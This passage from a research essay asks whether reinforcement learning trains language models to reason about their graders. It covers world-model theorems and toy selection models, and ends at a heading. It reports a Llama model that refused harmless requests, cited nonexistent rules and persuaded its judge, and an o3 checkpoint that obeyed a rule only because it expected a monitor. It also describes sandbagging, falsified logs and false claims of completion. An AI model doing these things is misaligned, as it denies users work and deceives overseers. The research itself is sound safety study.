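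A prompt that resembles a famous programming benchmark suggests hidden tests, while one that resembles a staged safety scenario suggests a judge looking for honesty. Because the graders differ, a model may earn reward by telling these prompts apart, and so indirectly acquire some ability to recognise tests. That would fit the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found ambiguous between training and evaluation, since a model that only needs to guess the grader gains little from distinguishing the two. The assumption also fails when developers train on feedback from real users, because reward then depends on real use too.

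So the argument from reward is weakest for the ability to tell a test from real use, which is the ability that worries safety researchers most. Outcome-based training may still produce it, but as a by-product of learning about evaluators or in some other way.

### What the world-model theorems prove

Two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind prove versions of the claim that every capable agent has to model its world. Neither result implies that capable agents have to model their graders, even though the grader is part of that world, so neither provides a quicker way to establish Payoff.

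Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. The agent makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable's value or adding noise to another, and tells the agent what has changed. They proved that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then in almost all such environments an observer could work out a complete causal model from its choices. The model covers all the variables that influence the utility and shows which ones affect which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the observer gets an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

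The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the coding example, terse code becomes the better choice once the probability of hidden tests passes 0.7. Suppose the developers announce that they will use only the hidden tests in a random fraction $m$ of cases and keep the usual mixture of graders in the rest. An optimal agent will switch to terse code when $m$ passes 0.25, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. An observer who knows the four scores and sees where the agent switches can therefore calculate how often each grader is normally used. In this example, the hidden tests do 60% of the scoring.

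This only works because the agent responds correctly to every announced mixture. A model trained only on the usual mixture just needs to write explained code every time. From that behaviour, an observer could infer only that the tests account for less than 70% of the scoring. The theorem applies to agents that adapt to every change in their graders, so we can conclude little from it about models whose training never required them to adapt.

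Richens and Everitt also assume that the utility function is known and doesn't change, so their result doesn't show that an agent discovers what the grader rewards. They add that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify the right one. Likewise, a model cannot learn its grader's rule from rewards that fit several rules equally well.

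Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered new goals in place of new environments. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. It is competent if its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They proved that, for $n$ above 1, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from a competent agent's choices, with an error of at most

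$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is optimal on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. Agents that can handle longer goals, or that fail less often, must encode a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that broke the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they tested failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

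In the 2025 theorem, the agent has to encode how the environment responds to its actions, which is knowledge of the task set-up. The agent is given a goal and succeeds by reaching it, so there is no separate grader to model whose opinion could differ from the goal. In a programming task, the theorem might cover what happens when the agent runs a test file, but not how much the developers will count that file towards the score.

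Richens and colleagues also proved a second theorem that limits the first, showing that an optimal agent need not encode any world model if its goals all concern the immediate result of its next action. A language model that gives one answer and receives one score resembles this agent, if the whole answer counts as a single action. They also stress that their first theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. Even a version of the theorem that covered graders would not establish that the agent plans with its model of the grader.

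### A policy that learned to mislead its judge

Because there is no general theorem, the case for Payoff depends on how far real graders depart from what their designers want. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured this for language models that judge open-ended writing. They wanted to know whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit than judges that score immediately.

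The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference for good judgement. It scored about 164,000 training examples on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three small language models with reinforcement learning, using the small judges' scores as the reward. Finally, the reference judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

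The models trained against non-reasoning judges showed familiar reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score from the judge used in training, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. Using a larger judge only delayed this. The models trained against reasoning judges scored well with both judges. Their reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed quickly, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the models had found an effective strategy after enough exploration.

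The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. In every one, the model refused a harmless request, cited a nonexistent rule and added text to persuade the judge that the refusal was correct. The reference judge gave such answers high marks, even though its instructions already contained rules against manipulative outputs. Rewriting those instructions several times to target this strategy did not help.

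The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama model scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's much larger o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the hard-prompts section. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Models trained from the other two starting models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result may depend a good deal on the starting model.

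Ordinary tests of the judges gave little warning. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 for agreement with the reference judge, slightly better than the 85.9 of the reasoning judge behind the Llama result. Those tests used answers that other models had written normally, and a judge can be accurate on such answers but badly wrong about the unusual ones a model finds by optimising against it.

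The experiment is good evidence that exploiting a judge's quirks can raise the score. An answer that ignored the user's request scored higher than a small model apparently could by trying to fulfil it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the model represented its judge. The Llama model did not write a chain of thought, and it faced the same judge throughout training. By the formula above, knowing the rule had no value in any single episode, because the rule never varied. Although the model's text reads as though it were written for an evaluator, training could have found that text by trial and error, just as it found the misleading position of the mechanical claw. Success with GPT-4.1 does not prove understanding either, since two judges may share a weakness.

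Højmark and colleagues' test, which changes a model's beliefs, could help show whether the model was responding to what it believed about its grader. Experiments that steer a model's internal activations link grader awareness to reward more directly.

### The same skill in the service of users

Developers can't simply train models to stop guessing what their readers want. A user who asks for a program may be a beginner who needs explanations or an engineer who doesn't want them. If $g$ stands for the user's preferences and $R$ for the user's satisfaction, the coding example describes ordinary helpfulness, and the extra 0.18 comes from understanding the user.

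Everitt and colleagues analyse the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward when a user clicks on them. Its designers want it to adapt to each user's interests, but not to show polarising posts that change the user's opinions and make the clicks easier to predict. Both behaviours can raise the number of clicks, and so the reward. Everitt and colleagues define a separate incentive for influencing something that affects the reward, as opposed to learning about it. This incentive exists when an agent can raise its reward by acting through a particular variable, here the user's opinions.

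The distinction also applies to graders. A model that works out that a judge prefers explained code, and then explains its code well, is using information about the judge. The refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues worked by changing what the judge believed about the answer and the rules. A model skilled at inferring its reader's preferences can do either, and a reward based only on the judge's score does not favor the first.

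## When training selects for reasoning about the grader

Even if a model scores higher on some tasks when it thinks about its grader, training will strengthen this thinking only if the model already does it in some attempts and no simpler habit scores as well. The Selection premise requires both conditions. So far, the argument for this premise relies mostly on toy models, which are small sets of equations that leave out nearly everything about a real training run but show which quantities would determine the outcome.

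### A race between two strategies

This example uses invented numbers. A model can approach a task with grader reasoning, which means working out what will score well before answering, or with a local habit that suits one environment (a type of training task together with its grader). Each strategy has a weight, and the model uses strategies with larger weights more often. Grader reasoning starts with a weight of 0.0001, and each habit starts with 0.01. Every update, from any environment, adds 0.01 to the natural logarithm of grader reasoning's weight. Each update in a habit's own environment adds 0.02 to the logarithm of that habit's weight, and updates in other environments leave it unchanged.

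If training rotates through $N$ environments, each habit gains an average of $0.02/N$ per update. Grader reasoning has to close a hundredfold gap, so the number of updates it needs is

$$T = \frac{\ln 100}{0.01 - 0.02/N}$$

With 2 environments the denominator is zero because both strategies grow at the same pace, so the habit keeps its hundredfold lead however long training lasts. With 20 environments each habit gains 0.001 per update, and grader reasoning overtakes them after about 510 updates, when both weights are about 0.017. By then each habit has had only about 26 updates of its own.

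Grader reasoning overtakes the habits here because every environment reinforces it, even though a habit gains twice as much from each update in its own environment. The extra tokens that grader reasoning uses can reduce or eliminate this advantage. With 20 environments, if they cut its gain per update from 0.01 to 0.006, it needs about 920 updates to overtake the habits. If they cut the gain to 0.001 or less, it never overtakes them.

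The example assumes that grader reasoning transfers perfectly between environments and that habits don't transfer at all. It also treats the gains as fixed, whereas a real model gets better at whatever it practises.

### Meinke's model of reward-seeking

In *Physics of RL*, Meinke, a co-author of the anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, lets both strategies improve during training. He sorts every attempt into one of two classes, depending on whether it contains reward-seeking reasoning. He calls a model reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning. This definition depends on what the model thinks, whereas Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how a model responds to changed beliefs. The reasoning can be about what the grader wants or about what will change the model's parameters, and Meinke doesn't assume that a reward-seeking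 model behaves badly.

Three quantities describe the model in each environment: the probability $p$ that an attempt contains grader reasoning, the average reward $s$ of attempts that contain it, and the average reward $h$ of attempts that don't. Meinke calls $s$ the reward-seeking skill and $h$ the local skill. The expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,h$$

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. During training, grader reasoning becomes more frequent when $s$ is above $h$ and less frequent when $s$ is below $h$. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it and the higher its "learnability", a number that Meinke sets for each skill. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score. Progress in one environment partly carries over to the others, and the frequency of grader reasoning, the reward-seeking skill and the local skill may carry over to different degrees.

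Differentiating the formula for $R$ shows that, under plain gradient ascent, the log-odds of grader reasoning, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, grow at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(s-h)$, while the log-odds of the local skill grow in proportion to $(1-p)h(1-h)$. If $p$ is 0.001, $s$ is 0.8 and $h$ is 0.4 at the start, these expressions are about 0.0004 and 0.24. With equal learnabilities, the log-odds of the local skill therefore grow 600 times as fast at first. By the time grader reasoning could become common, the local skill may work just as well, and training would then no longer favour one over the other.

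Meinke found that training in a single environment can select for reasoning about the grader in two cases. In the first, the model starts out clearly better at this reasoning than at the local skill, which improves slowly. In the second, the model starts with no advantage in this reasoning but improves at it so quickly that it exceeds the local skill.

With many identical environments, the equations keep the same form but the learning speeds change. Meinke adds up the progress that carries over between environments. If a fraction $c$ of a quantity's change in one environment transfers to each of the others, the quantity changes $1+(N-1)c$ times as fast with $N$ environments as with one. For example, if grader reasoning transfers at 0.5 and local skill at 0.02, then with 20 environments grader reasoning spreads 10.5 times as fast and local skill improves 1.4 times as fast. More diverse training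 therefore lets grader reasoning spread before local skill catches up.

Meinke then asked how many environments it takes for grader reasoning to prevail from a given starting probability. He took a case where grader reasoning starts with an advantage in skill and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. The boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability raised the required number of environments by about the same factor. A model that almost never thinks about its grader could still end up doing so habitually if it trained in enough different environments.

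The straight line holds only if training continues until nothing changes any more, as it did in Meinke's model. In the two-strategy example with a limit of 1,000 updates, grader reasoning needs 4 environments if it starts at 0.0001, 7 at 0.00001 and 26 at 0.000001. Below about 0.0000005, no number of environments is enough. Developers stop training at some point, so a very rare way of thinking may never catch up in practice, even where the long-run result favours it.

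Meinke also used a coding model to write a simulation in which the environments differ. He placed them at random points in a space, let progress carry over more between nearby points, and varied the starting skills and learning speeds. In three different spaces, one with 100 dimensions, he again found that a lower starting probability required more environments, with similar slopes. Only the slopes are meaningful, because he rescaled each space to make the results comparable. The result also depends on two assumptions, that grader reasoning gives an advantage in skill on average and that it transfers no worse than local skills do. The toy model was supposed to help determine whether these are true of real language models, but it can't count as evidence for them because it assumes them.

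Some of Meinke's simplifications probably make grader reasoning harder to reach. He assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help the model when it reasons about the grader. He calls this unrealistic, because a model that has learned to program can presumably use that skill whatever it is thinking about. Dropping the assumption would make grader reasoning easier to reach. Other simplifications, such as sorting attempts into only two classes and adding up transfers linearly, could distort the result in either direction.

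### The objection from cost

Meinke's equations include no penalty for using one strategy rather than another, and he says in a footnote that he ignores penalties for long chains of thought. One commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted the model to include a penalty and gave two reasons, which have opposite implications.

Learning hundreds of separate skills takes a lot of training. If one general way of thinking earned the same reward on every task, training should settle on it almost regardless of where it started. But reasoning about the grader may depend on those separate skills. For example, recognizing that hidden tests will check for edge cases helps only a model that can write code to handle them. If the model has to learn that skill anyway, reasoning about the grader is extra work, and the model might do better to put the effort into the skill.

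The second possibility is more damaging for tasks with good graders, because knowing about a good grader replaces very little of what the model would otherwise have to learn. But where graders share a weakness, such as favoring confident answers, knowing about that weakness could replace many separate habits.

The same commenter considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalises across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic also generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. This point also limits Meinke's result, because diverse training favours every broadly useful way of thinking, including careful checking, planning and rereading the instructions. Reasoning about the grader competes with all of these as well as with narrow habits, and a model with only two classes of attempt can't represent that competition.

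Another commenter thought Meinke's notion of learnability was a real addition. A model that reasons about how it will be scored might find effective strategies sooner, even if its reasoning is poor at first. The commenter also thought the opposite quite plausible, since a drive specific to the task may make the best strategies easier to think of.

### How starting dispositions decide the outcome

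Meinke's model takes the starting probability of grader reasoning as given. Geodesic Research, a group that tries to give models good dispositions that last through reinforcement learning, built a toy model to show how much the starting point matters. It has a single task and a few possible actions. The model chooses action $i$ with probability $w_i$, which depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$, and gets reward $r_i$. If $\bar r$ is the average reward, then gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

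$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage over the average. The factor $w_i$ appears because training can reinforce an action only when the model tries it. If two actions earn the same top reward, their advantages are equal, but the more probable one gets the larger update. Its probability then grows relative to the other's, which Geodesic Research calls a rich-get-richer effect.

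Suppose a model solves a task directly in 2% of attempts, solves it equally well by reasoning about the grader in 1%, and fails in the rest. Under this equation, by the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, it solves the task directly in about 97% and by reasoning about the grader in about 2%. The ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 50:1, even though both strategies earned the same reward. If reasoning about the grader had started out more common than solving the task directly, it would have remained so.

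*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves the general result for a model that mixes several fixed strategies. Under continuous gradient ascent, every strategy that earns less than the maximum eventually disappears. Among those that earn the maximum, a strategy that starts out more probable than another keeps increasing its lead. The proof assumes that the strategies don't improve, whereas Meinke's model allows them to.

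Real training uses a limited number of attempts at each step, so the outcome depends partly on chance. Geodesic Research simulated repeated runs from a starting point where two equally good actions had the same probability. Some runs ended with one action and some with the other, depending on which the model tried early on. Results varied more with small batches and a high learning rate. Two developers could therefore use the same starting model and tasks but get different amounts of grader reasoning, which would weaken the claim that such reasoning is convergent.

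Training eventually favors the strategy that earns more reward, even if that strategy starts out rare. In another simulation, honest attempts earned 0.8 on average, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, and a hack that always worked earned 1. From equal starting probabilities, the model learned to hack. When hacking started out rare enough, the model learned the honest solution first and switched to the hack only after much longer training. In the sampled version, even starting points that looked safe led to hacking in some runs, because the model tried the hack early by chance.

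This counts against the two-strategy example above, which assumed that grader reasoning would gain as much at a weight of 0.0001 as at 0.1. If a strategy's gains shrink in proportion to its rarity, grader reasoning needs far more than 510 updates to overtake the other strategy. But Geodesic Research trains on only one task, so its model can't show the benefit of being useful in many. These effects work in opposite directions, and it would take experiments to find out which is larger in a language model.

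Some experimental evidence supports the effect of the starting point. Geodesic describes work by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned language models on mixed transcripts so that each model began reinforcement learning with a blend of strategies. They found that the models then learned in a similar way to the toy model. Geodesic notes that these models were built for the experiment and would like to see examples that arise more naturally.

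### Turner's objection

In both toy models, training can reinforce thoughts about reward. A well-known objection is that reinforcement learning gives a system no particular reason to have reward as its goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, traces the dispute to Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and a reply by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

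The objection concerns which computations an update strengthens. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the robot's computations at that moment, which are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns that the button exists, training still won't have reinforced thoughts about the button. The robot might even avoid pressing the button itself, because the resulting updates could make it stop tidying up.

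Selecting for reward also doesn't guarantee a system that pursues reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but most people don't organise their lives around spreading theirs. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a red door, training favours going to red things as much as it favours getting reward.

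A program that searches through possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward has reward as its target by construction. The policy gradient methods used on language models don't work this way, because reward only scales the update after the attempt is over. Even if Gwern's claim about a broad range of algorithms is true, it may therefore not apply to language models.

Pretraining has weakened the objection since 2022. One argument for the objection was that a system early in reinforcement learning has no concept of reward, so there are no thoughts about reward to reinforce, and by the time it learns the concept it has already formed other goals. This argument doesn't apply to a language model that learned the concept in pretraining, because reinforcement learning can amplify its early mentions of reward through the same mechanism the objection describes.

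The objection is still a reason to read the evidence carefully. A model that writes "to get a high reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating stories about AI systems, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or pursuing it for its own sake. The objection concerns the last of these. The use claim requires much less than a model pursuing reward for its own sake, so someone can fully accept the objection and still accept Selection.

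### Mallen's behavioral selection model

Mallen asks which patterns of thought would survive the whole training process, rather than what reward does to a model's thoughts at any one moment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains the method. Mallen diagrams the consequences that a model's actions can have, including that the pattern of thought behind an action still influences the model after release. He then looks for the patterns whose actions in training do most to bring about that influence.

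He finds three families. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at a close cause of selection, such as reward. Schemers aim at being selected because it helps with some long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as hardcoding the answers to tests and flattering users, that together happen to produce the behaviour training favours. The versions of all three that training favours most behave identically in training, and all hack the reward when they can. They would differ after release, where a kludge has no reason to pursue reward by methods unlike those it learned.

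In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen develops the idea and gives a reason to expect something simpler than a kludge. A single aim that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than a narrow motive is. Meinke's model expresses the same advantage as transfer. Schemers share this simplicity, but they also have to reason that good scores serve their long-term goal. During training, that extra step only leads to behaviour a fitness-seeker would have produced anyway, so it might weaken.

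Mallen also thinks that reward has no special status among the aims in this family. When developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, a model that cares about the whole episode's reward behaves identically to one that cares only about the reinforcement of its current action. A model might instead aim to be deployed, regardless of the effect on its reward. Developers who notice a reward-seeker and train against it could end up with a model that aims to be deployed, which would be harder to notice because it has a reason to hide its aim.

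Mallen's model has the strength of covering both kludges and grader-focused aims. This also limits how much it can support Selection, because only fitness-seekers and schemers need to know that they are being selected. Behaviour in training doesn't distinguish them from a kludge, so which one emerges depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors: simplicity, the AI's starting dispositions and anything else that makes one pattern easier to learn. He thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. He also regrets not making clear earlier that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which he thinks could turn out to be the main influence.

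### The demand-characteristics account

Mallen and Meinke ask which patterns training would favour, but neither explains why a model would think about graders. One account is based on the psychological concept of demand characteristics, which are cues that let volunteers guess what an experiment is about and may lead them to change their behaviour to suit. A volunteer who has read the experimenter's earlier papers, for example, may give the expected result only because they want to be a good subject.

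A language model is in a similar position after pretraining. When a prompt looks like a benchmark or a safety test, the model may guess what the test is for, because the text it learned from makes such a guess likely. Where these guesses raise the score, training makes them more frequent. The model doesn't need a prior desire for reward, and nothing in the process has to go wrong.

This fits the part of Turner's objection that survives, since knowing about a reward signal is different from being driven by it. It also supplies the starting probability that Meinke's model needs. The main evidence offered for it is a new interpretation of how talk of evaluation spread during part of o3's training, which researchers had discussed in connection with scheming. That interpretation is plausible, but all the data came from settings that resembled evaluations, so they can't show what the model does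 when those cues are missing. It is also unclear whether the account describes a stable end state, because guessing that begins as a response to cues could become a general aim if enough environments reinforce it.

A sceptic could give an even simpler explanation, that the model is only following instructions or trying to please, as it was trained to do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a rigid, impersonal scoring rule that conflicts with the task, so that following the rule would please nobody.

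### Telling the accounts apart

Good scores are compatible with every account, so the useful experiments change something that matters under only some of them. The table shows what to expect if each account were the full explanation, though a real model could be a mixture.

| Experiment | Collection of habits | Guessing set off by cues | Reward as an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the model believes the grader rewards | Behaviour stays much the same | Behaviour follows the new belief | Behaviour follows the new belief |
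| Remove the signs of grading from a familiar task | Behaviour stays much the same | Thoughts about graders become rarer | The model may go on acting as if something will grade it |
| Offer reward for leaving the task undone | The model does the task | Depends on what the model thinks the offer is testing | The model takes the reward |

The most developed of these methods is changing the model's beliefs. OpenAI reports that sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during one training run, while other sensitivities stayed comparatively flat. Fixed habits alone are unlikely to explain this, but the result doesn't show whether the model was guessing from cues or pursuing an aim.

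Offering reward for an unfinished task comes closer to separating them. In a version Mallen calls an honest test, developers truthfully give a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about present reward should accept, but one that aims to be deployed should decline because it can work out that accepting would count against it. The second model would then look the same as a well-behaved one. The test also works only if the model believes the offer, and a model with much experience of staged scenarios has good reason to doubt it.

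The demand-characteristics account also makes a prediction about training. If developers took two copies of a model, taught one of them more about how companies grade models, and put both through the same reinforcement learning, thoughts about graders should increase more in the better-informed copy. Researchers would also have to check that this wasn't a general improvement in its reasoning.

To test his own model, Meinke proposes starting with small language models, where researchers can set its quantities directly. They would fine-tune a language model to reason about graders at a chosen rate, pick environments where this helps, and train on one environment at a time, then several together. If he is right, grader reasoning should be able to become dominant from a lower starting rate when there are more environments. Repeating each run with different random seeds would test Geodesic's prediction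 that early luck matters. Meinke thinks checking the individual assumptions in existing large training runs is hopelessly difficult because too much changes at once. Those runs can still show whether reasoning about graders becomes more common as training goes on.

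## How reasoning about graders grew during the training of o3

The most detailed public record of a large run covers part of the training of OpenAI's o3. Meinke wrote *Physics of RL* after he and his colleagues saw reward-seeking reasoning emerge in practice, and he wanted to know whether a peculiarity of the training set-up had caused it. The o3 record can't answer that question, but it shows what such reasoning looks like as it grows.

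In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training against scheming. They noted that the finished o3 sometimes remarked in its chain of thought that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. The researchers then searched o3's training for the origin of the remarks, and in March 2026 Schoen and Nitishinskaya published a longer analysis of the findings.

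### The checkpoints and the tests

The checkpoints come from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning in which OpenAI trained only for capabilities, before it began safety training or used any alignment environments. The order matters because alignment training often uses staged scenarios, and a model that has seen many of them might learn to recognise them for that reason alone.

The researchers ran the checkpoints on the alignment tests from the 2025 study and on tests of hard engineering work that OpenAI uses internally to measure capabilities. An automated monitor checked the chains of thought for metagaming. The researchers also tracked a narrower category, alignment-evaluation awareness, in which the model writes that the scenario is a test of its alignment. On the five tests they studied most closely, nearly every chain of thought in the narrower category also counted as metagaming,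 and the few exceptions looked like grading errors.

| Test | Situation | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Survey falsification | The model privately answers a survey that will decide what it may do in a later deployment, then has to give a copy to a safety board that refuses upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking | Giving the board altered answers |
| Sandbagging | The model learns that a high score on a set of questions will cost it some abilities and its deployment | Answering badly on purpose |
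| Impossible coding | The model gets a software task that nobody could complete | Claiming to have completed it |
| Log falsification | The model has to record values that exceed a required threshold, and faces penalties for them | Falsifying the log |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The model plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or defect | Deceiving the other player to score more |

In the last two tests, the instructions push the model hard towards a goal. Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose these five tests for how easily they could connect them to their systems, and they see no principled reason to average over this set.

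### What rose and what stayed flat

Metagaming rose on both the alignment and the capability evaluations. Stated awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations but stayed at zero on the capability evaluations, so the model had not picked up a habit of calling every evaluation an alignment test.

The rise on the alignment tests is some evidence for the Generality premise. This training contained no alignment tests, so it could not have rewarded the model for spotting one, and whatever it strengthened had spread to a kind of task it never graded. The obvious candidate is a general habit of asking what will score well. That habit would lead the model to think about hidden tests when it works on an engineering problem, and to think that somebody is checking its honesty when it reads a staged story about falsified records. This would explain both the zero on capability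 tests and the increase in metagaming on both kinds of test, but the researchers did not run an experiment that isolates the habit.

Reasoning models often write more as training proceeds, and a longer chain of thought has more room for metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether length alone could explain the increase. On the log test, the share of attempts with metagaming climbed steadily while the number of reasoning tokens per attempt stayed roughly constant. Length may still have contributed on other tests.

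Growing skill at recognising tests is also an unlikely explanation, because the checkpoints did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cautiously suggest that the change was in propensity rather than ability. They are probably right, but the lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that ability stayed the same. Telling tests from real use is also a different skill from recognising that a particular test concerns alignment.

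The researchers got a clearer result when they reversed the deployment rule in the sandbagging test. Both versions tell the model that it is being evaluated. In the default version, scoring above a certain threshold blocks deployment, while in the reversed version, scoring below that threshold does. The researchers counted how often the model talked about being evaluated, using a wide variety of definitions. Such talk rose significantly during training in the default version but not in the reversed one.

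Since the model knew in both cases that it was being tested, better recognition of tests cannot explain the difference. One possible explanation comes from the formula for the value of knowing the scoring rule. In the reversed version, answering well is the best policy under almost any theory of what the evaluators want, so the model gains little by working out which theory is right. In the default version, the evaluators might be rewarding accuracy or looking for signs of self-protection, and a model could even convince itself that they hope to see some cunning. If this explanation is correct, training had made the model think about its graders mainly where the conclusion could change its answer. Alternatively, the default scenario may just be odder and give the model more to comment on. But it was just as odd for the early checkpoints, so training must at least have changed how the model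 reacts to odd scenarios.

As training went on, the model reasoned explicitly about reward more across environments, and it increasingly searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. In one transcript picked out by Højmark and colleagues, a checkpoint found a hidden grading script and added unrelated text-parsing code to its program because the script checked for it.

Yet the rate of successful reward hacking that the researchers observed across all training environments stayed very low over the same period. This counts against the simple explanation that reasoning about the grader spread because it helped the model find ways to cheat. Such reasoning may also have helped the model earn reward honestly. For example, a model that reasons about what hidden tests will check may handle an awkward input it would otherwise have missed. Training reinforces the reasoning whether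 the reward was earned honestly or by cheating. The low rate also includes only the hacks that somebody detected.

A direct test of the Payoff premise would compare the rewards of attempts at the same task with and without reasoning about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not publish such a test. A forum commenter who seems to have had access to the run wrote that this reasoning appeared to bring higher reward by the end of training, but gave no figures.

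### What the model was thinking about

One version of the sandbagging test forbids the model to use code to work out its answers. A late checkpoint considered running code within its private reasoning, where it thought it might get away with it, but then reasoned that a monitor would see the function calls and decided to obey. On the impossible coding task, it wondered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. On the survey test, it reasoned that it could lie because the board had no way to check the copy, then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. On the log test, it wondered whether a language model would judge how believable its reply was or whether the scoring looked for keywords.

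Detectability matters in all of these passages. The first is the most awkward for safety researchers because the model followed the rule. Anyone looking only at its actions would have seen good behaviour, but its stated reason suggests that this depended on its belief that there was a monitor.

The model also developed its own terms for graders and overseers. It rarely used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in training, but it used them more often later, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the task's scenario that would score or oversee the model. The researchers found these terms only after extensive reading by hand. A monitor that searched for words like "test" or "grader" would have missed some of this reasoning, and more of it as training went on.

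"Redwood" became another such word. Redwood Research is a small AI safety organisation, but on the five tests the model used its name more often than "OpenAI", in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment in general. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood. The name must have come from text about AI safety, which fits the Knowledge premise, but the model used it too loosely to show that it knew who was testing it.

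More metagaming did not reliably make the model behave better or worse. At the late checkpoint, the monitor found metagaming in 54.9% of attempts at the log test, where the model misbehaved 95.2% of the time, and in 23.5% of attempts at the sandbagging test, where it misbehaved 1.7% of the time. These tests differ in many other ways, including how hard the instructions push the model, so a comparison within one test is more informative. On the survey test, the model came to consider a much wider range of ideas about what the environment rewarded, while its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated and ended close to where it had started.

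Other researchers had found in experiments that training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it broadly malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for a malicious persona in the o3 transcripts and found none. They also ran some of the published tests for emergent misalignment and saw no misaligned behaviour or reasoning.

Another experiment tried to change whether the model believed it was being tested or deployed. The researchers took pairs of texts that contrasted evaluation with deployment, computed the difference between the internal activations they produced, and shifted the model's activations along that direction as it worked. If the model's conduct depended on believing it was being tested, a shift towards "deployment" should have changed that conduct consistently. The results were mixed. On some tests, shifting the activations in either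 direction removed the misbehaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took this as support for their view that the model was not mainly reasoning about whether it was in evaluation or deployment. The method may also have been too imprecise, since a strong enough shift in any direction can disrupt what a model was about to do.

In some settings, the model almost never reasoned about graders. In a forum discussion of the results, one of the researchers gave three examples: very simple Python exercises, single questions about AI research in an ordinary chat, and about 100 scenarios in which a user explicitly permits something that would normally look alarming, such as deleting files. Only one of those scenarios, a request for a convincing phishing email to use in a training course, led to extended reasoning about grading. The model did reason about grading a good deal when asked to fix bugs in a codebase,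 even when the task had nothing to do with alignment.

The researcher's informal rule was to imagine a model trained only on capability tasks with rewarded outcomes, and to ask when thinking about oversight would have helped it. It wouldn't help on an easy exercise with one obviously correct solution. It could help on a hard bug, which may have several plausible fixes when the hidden tests accept only some of them. The rule fits the Payoff premise well, but the researcher offered it after seeing the pattern, and nobody seems to have used it to predict results on new tasks.

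### An instruction against a hint

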